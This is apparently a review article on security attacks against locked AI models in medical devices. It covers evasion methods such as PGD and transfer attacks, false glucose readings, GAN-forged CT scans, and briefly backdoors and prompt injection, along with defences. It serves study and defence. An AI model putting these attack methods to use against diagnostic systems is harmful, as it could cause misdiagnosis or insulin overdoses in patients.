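# Attacks on locked AI models in medical devices during use: confidentiality, integrity and availability

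## What a locked AI model is and how an attacker can reach it in a medical device

Many medical devices now contain artificial intelligence (AI) that marks suspicious areas on scans, detects irregular heart rhythms or recommends insulin doses. This AI is a model, which is a mathematical function with numerical settings, called parameters, that the manufacturer fits to example data before release. Most of these models are locked, meaning their parameters stay fixed while the device is in use on patients and change only when the manufacturer issues a new version.

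Locking a model makes the device easier to test but does not keep attackers out. An attacker can alter the scan or reading that reaches the model, tamper with the file that holds the parameters, change the result before it appears on the screen, or keep the computer so busy that the result arrives too late. Other attackers may want to copy the model, or to work out from its outputs whose medical records were used to train it. All of these attacks centre on inference, which means running a trained model on a new input to get an output. How dangerous each attack is depends mostly on where in the device the attacker gets in and what steps come between the model's output and its effect on the patient.

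### The FDA's definition of "locked"

The usual definition of a locked model comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives "the same result each time the same input is applied" and does not change with use. Its examples are static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers.

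A model with parameters θ turns an input x into an output y = f(x; θ). If θ is constant, the same x always gives the same y. In an adaptive model, a learning process revises θ after release. As the FDA described it, the algorithm first learns from new cases, and then an update puts the revised version into use. The same scan can therefore get different answers before and after an update.

According to the agency, the AI software it had authorised by 2019 was typically locked, and a manufacturer would probably need a new review to change an algorithm beyond its original authorisation. A weakness in a locked model lasts until a new version replaces the model.

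### Why a language model can be locked and still vary

The FDA's definition of a locked algorithm has two conditions: the same input gives the same result, and use does not change the algorithm. An image classifier that meets one condition also meets the other, but a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, can stay unchanged and still give different results for the same input.

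Even when a manufacturer freezes every parameter of a language model, the output depends on the prompt (the manufacturer's standing instructions plus whatever the user types) and often on documents that the software retrieves from a database and adds to the prompt. The output can also vary by chance, because the model computes a probability for each possible next word and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "benign" has a probability of 0.7 and "suspicious" 0.3, identical inputs will produce "suspicious" in about three runs out of ten. A manufacturer can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely word, but the prompt and the documents can still change.

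The FDA's briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), describes non-generative models as generally reproducible, whereas manufacturers may intend generative products to give variable outputs for the same inputs. The agency's device centre published a discussion paper on generative devices in August 2026. A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), lists prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs) among the parts through which such a device can change. The underlying model may also belong to another company, which can update it. If that company can replace the model at will, the model is not locked in any useful sense, regardless of the version number the device displays.

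Each of these parts gives an attacker something else to tamper with. In *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026) observe that prompts "effectively act as code". Someone who controls the prompt can change what the device does without altering the model's parameters.

This may not concern any authorised device today. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI as of September 2026, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reported the same month that no marketed device uses it in a regulated way. This is hard to check from the public record. In a 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA was still encouraging manufacturers to give enough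 information in their public summaries for it to identify language-model functions in a later update. Chase and colleagues note that hospitals can also use language models outside any device, for instance to write visit reports.

### What locking removes

Poisoning means slipping bad examples into a model's training data so that it learns the wrong thing. Locking a model prevents attackers from doing this after release, because nothing that happens after that point feeds into θ. An adaptive model takes some of its training examples from the clinic, so anyone who can get false cases into the clinic's data can gradually shift its behaviour. Chase and colleagues add that continual learning may skip the independent check against a fixed test set, which might have revealed the attack.

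Locking does not protect the model from tampering before release. An attacker who tampers with the training data or the development servers puts the flaw into θ, and every device with that version then carries it. The worst case is a backdoor, a hidden rule learned from doctored examples that makes the model answer wrongly only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. A test set without the trigger will not expose the backdoor, and locking then preserves it.

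Field data can also affect the next version of the model if the manufacturer collects it for training, although the manufacturer then has a chance to test that version before release. In a device with a language model that retrieves documents, an attacker who can edit those documents gets an effect much like poisoning, even though the model's parameters stay frozen.

### The devices on the market

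The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs, which also relays the agency's warning that the list is not comprehensive. Mesko's breakdown by speciality puts 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology, 154 in cardiovascular medicine, 76 in neurology, 30 in anaesthesiology, 27 in gastroenterology and urology, and 22 in haematology. The typical locked model in medicine thus reads images. Far fewer models work on heart signals or glucose readings, but some of those affect treatment much more directly.

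Regulators distinguish software as a medical device from software in a medical device. The first serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device, and it runs on ordinary phones, workstations or servers. The second comes with the maker's own hardware, such as a scanner or an endoscopy unit. Of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, the consultancy Innolitics counted 63 as standalone software and 23 as AI embedded in hardware or imaging systems.

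Standalone software is exposed to the security weaknesses of the computer it runs on, which the software's manufacturer neither built nor maintains. Manufacturers have more control when they bundle the software with the device, but large hospital machines often stay in use for many years on outdated operating systems.

Public documents contain little information about how well manufacturers have examined these risks. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the FDA. For over 65% of the devices, they found either no information about a security assessment or a method that they judged inadequate. A manufacturer may have done an assessment and left it out of the summary, so the figure reflects what manufacturers disclosed at least as much as how carefully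 they assessed security.

### One reading on its way through a device

A person with diabetes might wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor that measures glucose under the skin. The monitor sends each reading by radio to a phone, which passes it to an online account. A dosing app fetches the reading from that account and preprocesses it by checking the units, lining it up with earlier readings and putting the numbers into the form the model needs. The model computes an insulin dose, the screen shows it, and the patient decides whether to inject. Mitra and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for one FDA-authorised app, in which readings arrive through the cloud or are entered by hand, a physician has a separate view, and some of the computing may happen on remote servers.

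A mammogram goes through similar steps. The scanner sends the image over the hospital network to an archive, the software crops and rescales it, the model marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist looks at the marks on a workstation. An attacker could act at any of these steps, but each requires a different kind of access.

| Point on the path | What an attacker could do there | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
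| Sensor or scanner | Feed it a false signal, or change its settings | Physical or close-range access, or control of the instrument's software |
| Link | Replace, delay or block data in transit | Radio range, or a position on the network |
| Storage | Alter, delete or encrypt stored readings and images | A user account, or a flaw in the server |
| Preprocessing | Change units, scaling or cropping | Permission to change software or settings on the host computer |
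| Model | Query it, copy it or replace its parameters | Ordinary use for queries; read access to copy the file; write access to replace it |
| Display or actuator | Change the result after the model has produced it | Control of the app, the workstation or the link to a pump |
| Clinician or patient | Mislead the person with a false message or report | A channel that the person trusts |

In the first three rows, an attacker does not need to break into the AI device itself. Mitra and colleagues call this kind of attack false data injection. The attacker replaces or alters measurements, so the model assesses a patient state that is not real. They manually examined the models in 15 authorised devices, the connected equipment and that equipment's known vulnerabilities, and concluded that 11 of the devices were susceptible. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death.

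That result shows plausible routes rather than completed attacks. The researchers matched devices with published weaknesses in the equipment and software around them, and had to guess which algorithm the manufacturer used for about half of the 15 devices. A false glucose reading would lead almost any dosing algorithm to a wrong dose, which makes the guesses less important.

### Security goals and the attacker's knowledge

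Security engineers classify the damage an attacker can do by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means protecting secrets, which in a medical device include patients' records and the model's parameters. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay unaltered. Availability means that the service works when someone needs it. According to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's objectives also include authenticity, authorisation and secure updatability. Authenticity and authorisation are largely ways to protect the first three goals, while secure updatability concerns repair.

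Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can calculate exactly how changing the input will change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. An app that stores its model on the patient's phone is more exposed to white-box attack than one that keeps the model on a remote server, because the phone's owner has the file. A black-box attacker may still collect enough outputs to train a surrogate model, which imitates the original, and study that instead. Because a locked model does not change between versions, the surrogate does not become outdated until a new version is released.

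*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, provides the reference vocabulary for these attacks. It covers the stage of the model's life when an attack occurs and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's catalogue entry (2026). For a locked model in service, the stage is already known, and the capabilities correspond to the access points in the table above. The goals divide the attacks as follows.

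Attacks on integrity make the device give a wrong answer. An attacker can inject false data, tamper directly with the model file or the output, or use evasion, which means making small, deliberate changes to an input so that the model errs. Another integrity attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text or image content in a language model's input and the model follows it as an instruction.

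Attacks on availability delay the model's answer or prevent it. An energy-latency attack does this with an input that makes the model use far more computation, time or battery than usual. Ransomware on the server has the same effect, and the attacker needs no knowledge of AI.

Attacks on confidentiality extract information. Model extraction copies the model. Membership inference reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data, and model inversion infers sensitive attributes of a person or reconstructs training data.

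Attacks do not always fit neatly into the categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt injection that breaches confidentiality by drawing personal information out of a language model. Attackers also often use extraction to prepare for evasion.

### From a breach to an injury

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are not defined in terms of a patient's health. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, provides separate terms for that. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a patient to the hazard, and harm is the resulting injury.

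In the glucose example, an attacker replaces a normal reading with a very high one. The model works correctly and recommends a large dose of insulin for a patient who needs none. The excessive dose is the hazard. The hazardous situation begins when the patient, trusting the screen, injects it. The harm is the dangerously low blood sugar that may follow, with confusion, seizures or worse. Risk managers often write the probability of harm as P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the chance that the hazardous situation arises and P₂ is the chance that it then leads to injury. Failure records help to estimate P₁ for a worn-out sensor, but they help much less for an attack because the attacker can choose the patient and the moment.

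An attacker can breach integrity without anyone being hurt, because each step that leads to harm can fail to happen. The app may refuse any dose above a set limit. The patient may feel well, distrust the number and measure again. With the mammogram, a radiologist may look at a false mark and dismiss it.

A breach of confidentiality, such as copying a model, usually doesn't change anyone's treatment. It can still violate a patient's privacy, and Chase and colleagues point out that some attackers probe a model only to prepare a later attack.

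The harm from losing availability depends on whether clinicians can work without the software. A radiologist whose AI software stops working can read the images unaided, but some clinics cannot deliver treatment without their software. Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, that affected cancer treatment at over 170 facilities.

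Kato and colleagues keep damage to the information system and effects on people in separate parts of their map because people can also be harmed when someone misuses an AI system that is working properly. In medical devices, ordinary faults are another cause of harm. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse events reported to the FDA for devices with machine learning, in which over 80% of the events involved problems with acquiring data. A loose sensor, for example, can give the model the same false reading that an intruder could.

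## Evasion: small changes to an input that make the model wrong

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes small changes to a scan or signal that all push the model's output in the same direction. A person usually can't notice them. Researchers have used evasion to make models misread X-rays, skin photographs, tissue samples and heart recordings. These were laboratory studies, mostly on research models, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often anyone attempts such an attack.

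### Finding the worst small change

When a manufacturer trains a model, it computes a loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer y, and adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss small. An evasion attacker does the reverse, holding θ fixed and adjusting the input to make the loss large. If δ is the change to the input x, the attacker's problem is:

max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

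‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel or sample, and ε is the limit on that change. A larger ε makes the attack stronger and easier to see. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can instead minimise the loss for that answer.

With white-box access, the attacker can calculate the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method uses it once:

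x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x; θ), y))

Each pixel moves by the full ε, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative. This is quick but crude, because the gradient at x describes the model only in the neighbourhood of x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ; θ), y)) )

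Here Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. About twenty steps usually produce a much stronger attack than a single step.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to change a diagnosis, as an invented example shows. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, sums the results to get a score s, and converts s into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker adds 0.01 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each pixel with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, so all 10,000 raise it by 1.0. A score of −0.5 becomes +0.5, and the probability rises from about 0.38 to 0.62. A device that reports disease when the probability is above 0.5 would then change its diagnosis.

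Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If every weight had size 0.01 and each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as under the deliberate change. Neural networks consist largely of linear pieces, though they are not linear overall. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives this partial linearity as the usual explanation of why evasion works on them.

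### Attacking without the parameters

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it. The simplest way is to nudge one pixel at a time, resubmit the image and see how the reported probability changes. For the linear example that would take 10,001 queries, so practical methods nudge many pixels at random and average the results. If the device reports only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that preserve the error.

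Either search can take thousands of queries. Someone who owns a copy of the device can run them at their own pace, and because the model is locked, all the answers come from the same unchanged model. On a hospital's server, the attacker would have to submit thousands of nearly identical scans, which an administrator could notice or limit.

An attacker can avoid most of these queries through transfer, which means preparing the altered input on a surrogate model, whose gradient is available, and then submitting it to the real device. This often works because models with similar training tend to respond to the same patterns. The attacker can get a surrogate by copying the target (covered in a later section), but a public model may be similar enough. Finlayson and colleagues noted that nearly all of the most successful published systems in medical imaging started from one of a few public networks.

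### Early experiments on images and heart signals

Finlayson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. They also tested patches, which are conspicuous. The attacker optimises one patch over the whole training set, at many positions and angles, so that it works on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches taken from ordinary images of the target class. The accuracies were as follows.

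| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred from a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The surrogates had the same architecture as their targets, which made transfer easier than it would be against an unknown product. Even so, the skin classifier correctly labeled more than a third of the transferred PGD images.

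Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that ordinary PGD left square steps in electrocardiograms (ECGs) that no heart produces. They therefore replaced each point of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours and ran the optimisation with this smoothing built in. They attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to stroke. The network classified about 88% of the test recordings correctly, and the attack changed its diagnosis for 74% of the ones it had got right. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the attack aimed for a diagnosis of "normal", which is the more dangerous error.

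Two specialists then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same diagnostic class. When asked to pick out the altered recording in a pair, they were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with the smoothed version. Guessing would give 50%. Han and colleagues also tested whether further noise would undo the errors. They added new random noise to one altered recording 1,000 times, smoothing the result each time, and the network misclassified all 1,000 versions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020.

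In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave attacked ECGs the same labels as the originals. The paper suggests this was because they judged the rhythm from the spacing of the peaks, while most of the changes fell in the valleys, where they looked like instrument noise.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (*Nature Communications*, 2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues edited the visible signs of cancer in mammograms rather than adding faint noise. They trained a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images, to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from abnormal ones. After these edits, the diagnostic model gave the opposite answer on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly. Removing a cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one did so in 209 of 319.

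Five breast-imaging readers then looked at 436 images, half of them edited, and said whether each was real. They caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Experience didn't obviously help, since the reader with the lowest score had 14 years in the field and the one with the highest had seven. The readers then studied 100 pairs of real and edited images side by side and tried again on new images. Two caught more fakes (up from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%), two barely changed, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. The reader who reached 65% also mistook more real images for fakes, recognising only 49% of them as real, down from 65%.

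The diagnostic model mostly read the edited mammograms correctly, but what they depicted was false. When the model was scored against what the images had been edited to show, its area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real mammograms. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The study is therefore closer to the forged scans of the next section, though its results are often grouped with evasion. The readers never had to make a diagnosis, so the study did not measure how many patients they would have misdiagnosed.

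### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and add a small classifier for their own task. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven such models, which turn images of stained tissue into lists of numerical features. They looked for one fixed pattern that, when added to any image, would change its features as much as possible.

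The researchers optimised the pattern on the model UNI2-h, using 900 images and about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. On new images of colorectal tissue, it cut UNI2-h's accuracy at distinguishing nine tissue types from 97.37% to 12.27%, about the level of guessing. It also reduced the accuracy of two models they had not used to make it, Virchow2 (from 97.23% to 25.52%) and Prov-GigaPath (from 96.42% to 48.69%). Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect, as expected from the linear example. On images from a separate collection covering other organs, accuracy fell less, by around 20%.

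Wang and colleagues also found a trade-off between a pattern's effect on its target and its effect on other images and models. Patterns made for individual images reduced accuracy on those images to zero but left accuracy on other images at 95%. Randomly masking parts of the calculation used to make a pattern weakened it against UNI2-h but made it more effective against other models, apparently because it could no longer depend on one model's peculiarities.

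Transfer is a problem for manufacturers that build on a public foundation model. They can keep their own classifier secret, but anyone can download most of what they need for an attack. Still, the experiment falls well short of changing a cancer diagnosis. The models sorted small squares of tissue by type, whereas a diagnostic product may combine thousands of squares from a slide. The experiment also allowed the pattern to make large changes, of up to 20 in each colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

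Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, are also vulnerable to transfer attacks. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, used four public image models as surrogates. Their method outlines the medically important region and leaves it untouched, then alters up to ten patches of the background. The changes draw the model's attention to those patches and make the surrogates' representation of them resemble that of a chosen false diagnosis. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal.

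Ghosh and colleagues tested 1,000 images on six models and gave each attack a score from 0 to 1 that combined how well it changed the diagnosis with how similar the image remained. The score was 0.67 for the open model InternVL, about 0.41 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.34 for MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason before answering. The researchers infer that reasoning gives some protection, but the comparison can't establish this because the models differ in many other ways. The scores depend on a language model's judgement of the answers, so 0.41 doesn't mean that 41% of diagnoses were wrong. Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models. Still, attacks developed on small public surrogates had some effect on large commercial models whose parameters are private.

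Researchers have begun to question whether attacks should be limited to small changes. *SCAR* (2025), a paper on ECGs, argues that holding changes to about 10 microvolts makes a universal pattern clinically irrelevant, and instead reshapes the heartbeat into forms that resemble disease. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on pixel changes with an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which rebuilds the X-ray under the guidance of a short text prompt. The attacker leaves the generator and the classifier unchanged and adjusts only how the prompt is processed, until the classifier gets the rebuilt image wrong.

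Altering the images reduced AUROC from 0.79 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing, for a DenseNet classifier that detects a partly collapsed lung. For a DenseNet classifier that detects many diseases at once, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.49. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the single-disease test but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images, the visible evidence may have changed along with the model's answer, in which case the new answer is hardly a model error.

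Pal and colleagues' comparison with older attacks also calls for caution. Their PGD attack barely affected ResNet, one of the single-disease classifiers, lowering its AUROC from 0.756 to 0.745. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues had used PGD to reduce the AUROC of similar networks to zero. The older attacks in the new study probably ran at weak settings, so its claim that the generator-based attack is stronger is less well supported than its finding that the attack works. Pal and colleagues also used the classifiers' gradients throughout and left transfer to unknown models for future work.

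### Why not simply replace the scan?

Critics of this research point out that an attacker who can alter a scan usually has easier ways to do harm, such as swapping in another patient's scan, deleting the scan or editing the final report, none of which requires mathematics. *Jekyll* (2021), a paper on faking medical images, observes that the attack may also achieve nothing, because a radiologist will look at the altered X-ray and see that it still shows a healthy patient. According to *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020), Han's team accepted that a hacker would need direct access to the data from a real device, which is unlikely.

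The objection seems right for an outsider who has broken into a hospital's network. Evasion is a serious concern because of other attackers, especially people who already supply the images as part of their job. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if an AI model confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photo of another patient's melanoma, but medical images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, and the insurer could check for mismatched or repeated patients. A small perturbation to the patient's own image leaves it identifiable as that patient's. If the lesion is borderline, even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove the model's answer wrong.

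An insurer might instead perturb images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery, or a drug company might do the same to tumour scans in a trial. These cases are hypothetical, but Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $272 billion in actual medical fraud in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Fraud can also injure patients, as it would in the imagined dermatologist's case.

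In a physical attack, the attacker never touches a file. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could fix an optimised patch to the lens of a retinal camera so that it appears in every photograph. Ono and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built a signal generator that injects crafted heartbeats into the readings of an ECG sensor. Both attacks require access to the equipment, and anyone who looked at the photograph would notice the patch. An attacker with that access could also inject a wholly false heartbeat, which would be false data injection and would probably be easier.

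Whether these attacks survive human review is the least clear point. The specialists in Han and colleagues' study, like the clinician in Pal's, mostly read the altered inputs as they had read the originals. A clinician who reads the whole image independently would therefore still reach the right diagnosis and might notice that the software disagrees. The attack matters most when nobody reads the input, or when people read it only after the software has sorted or filtered it. A triage system could leave an urgent X-ray at the bottom of the list, and a wearable monitor could fail to report an arrhythmia. Some diagnostic software is designed to work without a clinician. The FDA authorised the first such image-reading system, for diabetic eye disease, in April 2018. When a clinician does check the result, the danger depends on automation bias, the tendency to defer to the software.

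### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training. During development, the manufacturer attacks its own model and trains it to give the right answers on the altered inputs. In the full version, this means choosing θ to minimise the average of the worst loss within the limit:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described earlier, and solving it repeatedly makes training slow. For a locked model, this training must also happen before release.

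Pal and colleagues tried a simpler form, adding ready-made altered images to the training data. Their multi-disease EfficientNet classifier had an AUROC of 0.80 on clean images and 0.44 under the generator-based attack. Training with 75% altered images raised the AUROC under that attack to 0.54, which is still barely better than chance, and raised it under PGD from 0.50 to 0.60.

Adversarial training can also make the model less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that it reduced the success of attacks on a skin-lesion classifier by 58%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12% and made training take about 1.8 times as long. These figures are weak evidence, because the paper describes an experiment that used a tool for poisoning training data, which is a different attack. The trade-off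 is well known, though, and Finlayson and colleagues saw it as an ethical problem. If attacks are rare, training that lowered accuracy by anywhere near 12% would harm many more patients through ordinary mistakes than it would protect from attackers.

Cleaning the input takes fewer resources. The device can blur an image slightly or compress it to try to destroy the fine pattern. In Pal and colleagues' test, blurring raised AUROC under the generator-based attack from 0.44 to 0.46, and JPEG compression to 0.465. Ghosh and colleagues had more encouraging results with added noise and a compression-based filter. Their attack's success score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on one open model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on a medical one. For ECGs, *CPR* (2025) notes that denoising often fails when the perturbation has the shape of a plausible heartbeat, presumably because the filter cannot tell it from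 the real signal. Filters can also remove real information, such as the tiny calcium deposits that may indicate breast cancer.

Another kind of check tests whether an image has changed since it was taken, without analyzing its content. The scanner can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, as soon as it takes the image. Software can then recompute the hash just before inference and compare the two. This would expose any perturbation added in between without reducing the model's accuracy, provided that the attacker can't also replace the stored hash. It would not detect a patch on the lens or a false signal at the electrode, because these alter the input before the hash is computed.

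Detectors try to recognise altered inputs by their statistics or by the unusual activity they cause inside the model. They can catch older attacks, but an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that both raises the model's loss and keeps the detector's score low. A fair test of any defence therefore has to include attacks designed to get around it.

Several early defences failed such tests. They hid the gradient, for instance by rounding the input so that tiny changes had no measurable effect, but they left the model's errors in place, and attackers could find those errors with an approximate gradient or a surrogate. Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in which promising defences of this type broke quickly. There is still little evidence about adaptive attackers in medicine. For example, Ghosh and colleagues appear to have tested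 filters on images prepared without those filters in mind. If so, an attacker who planned for the filters would probably do better.

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the device makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, above one half. Then no perturbation smaller than

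R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In practice the device estimates p from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and requires a great deal of extra computation, a drawback that *CPR* also notes.

With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The attack in the linear example moved 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, which gives a size of 1.0, about three times what the guarantee covers. Covering it at the same p would take noise with σ of about 0.78, which would hide most of what a radiologist looks for. A higher p would help, but a model's outputs on noisy copies of a borderline case are seldom that consistent. The guarantee also applies only to changes that are small by this measure.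 A patch on a lens is much larger, and an X-ray rebuilt by an image generator can be too, because it can differ slightly at almost every pixel while looking unchanged to a clinician.

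## Tampering with the data, the model file or the output

An attacker can feed the model false measurements, change its parameters or alter its output. Unlike evasion, these attacks don't depend on the model making mistakes about genuine scans and signals, and defences against small perturbations won't help. They require access to the equipment around the model or to the computer that runs it.

### False measurements

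False data injection, such as replacing a normal glucose reading with a very high one, works even if the model makes no mistakes, and making the model more accurate makes the attack more reliable.

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tried this on a model that predicts a patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Some apps use such predictions to suggest an insulin dose. Because the maker of the commercial app they had in mind keeps its algorithm secret, they used a published neural network that reads a series of values in order, and public records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The records cover eight weeks, with a reading about every five minutes.

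The imagined attacker can alter the glucose monitor's readings as they travel over Bluetooth to the phone. The attacker can't change the finger-prick results, meals and insulin doses that reach the app by other routes, but can read them on the compromised phone. The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low. A search tool tried altered readings and favoured those that misled the model most. Each false reading had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose, and 499 is the highest value in the records.

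Before the attack, the models' typical error (root mean square) averaged 18.3 mg/dL, and it rose in both the fasting and the after-meal attacks. The share of readings that the attack turned into a false prediction of high glucose varied a lot between patients:

| True glucose level | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

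Elnawawy and colleagues call this an evasion attack, but the false readings were already in the high range, so a model that predicted high glucose from them was working correctly. The attack sometimes failed, and the researchers suspect that some patients' richer histories produced models that were more resistant to it.

The study is weaker evidence about the rest of the attack. The researchers changed numbers in a dataset and relied on previously published exploits to argue that someone could do the same over Bluetooth. Their model predicted glucose rather than an insulin dose, so the fatal overdose they warn of is an inference, though a reasonable one. They knew of no real attack on a glucose management system.

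The patient has the best chance of noticing false glucose readings, because someone who feels shaky from low blood sugar while the screen shows 200 mg/dL has a reason to do a finger-prick test. A physician who reviews the records remotely sees the same false readings that the model receives.

Elnawawy and colleagues also point out that two flaws that are minor on their own can be serious together. An attacker who can both read insulin doses and rewrite glucose readings could use the doses to choose false readings that fit the patient's day, and the app is more likely to accept those.

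### Forged scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering gave the forged diagnosis in over 90% of cases, and most forgeries still fooled them after a warning. The radiologists were making diagnoses, unlike the readers of the edited mammograms in Zhou and colleagues' study, so the result is better evidence of what could happen to patients.

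Mirsky's team also tested whether an attacker could get the necessary access. With a hospital's permission, they attached a small computer to its network near a CT scanner and intercepted scans on their way to other machines. An outsider would need to get into the building or break into the network, while an employee might already have access.

A forged scan also defeats the main safeguard against evasion, an independent reading by a clinician, because the same false tumour appears in the image given to both the radiologist and the software. An earlier scan, a repeat scan or a biopsy could expose the forgery, but if the attacker has erased a real tumour from the image, nobody has a reason to check.

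### How many devices are exposed

In their review, Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 authorised devices open to false data injection. They based this on known flaws in connected equipment, not on actual attacks. Their table cites a specific published weakness for 11 of the 15, such as one in an image archive, an endoscope camera or a portable heart monitor. For the other four it lists only a general channel, such as Bluetooth or the internet, so they presumably counted only the devices with a published weakness.

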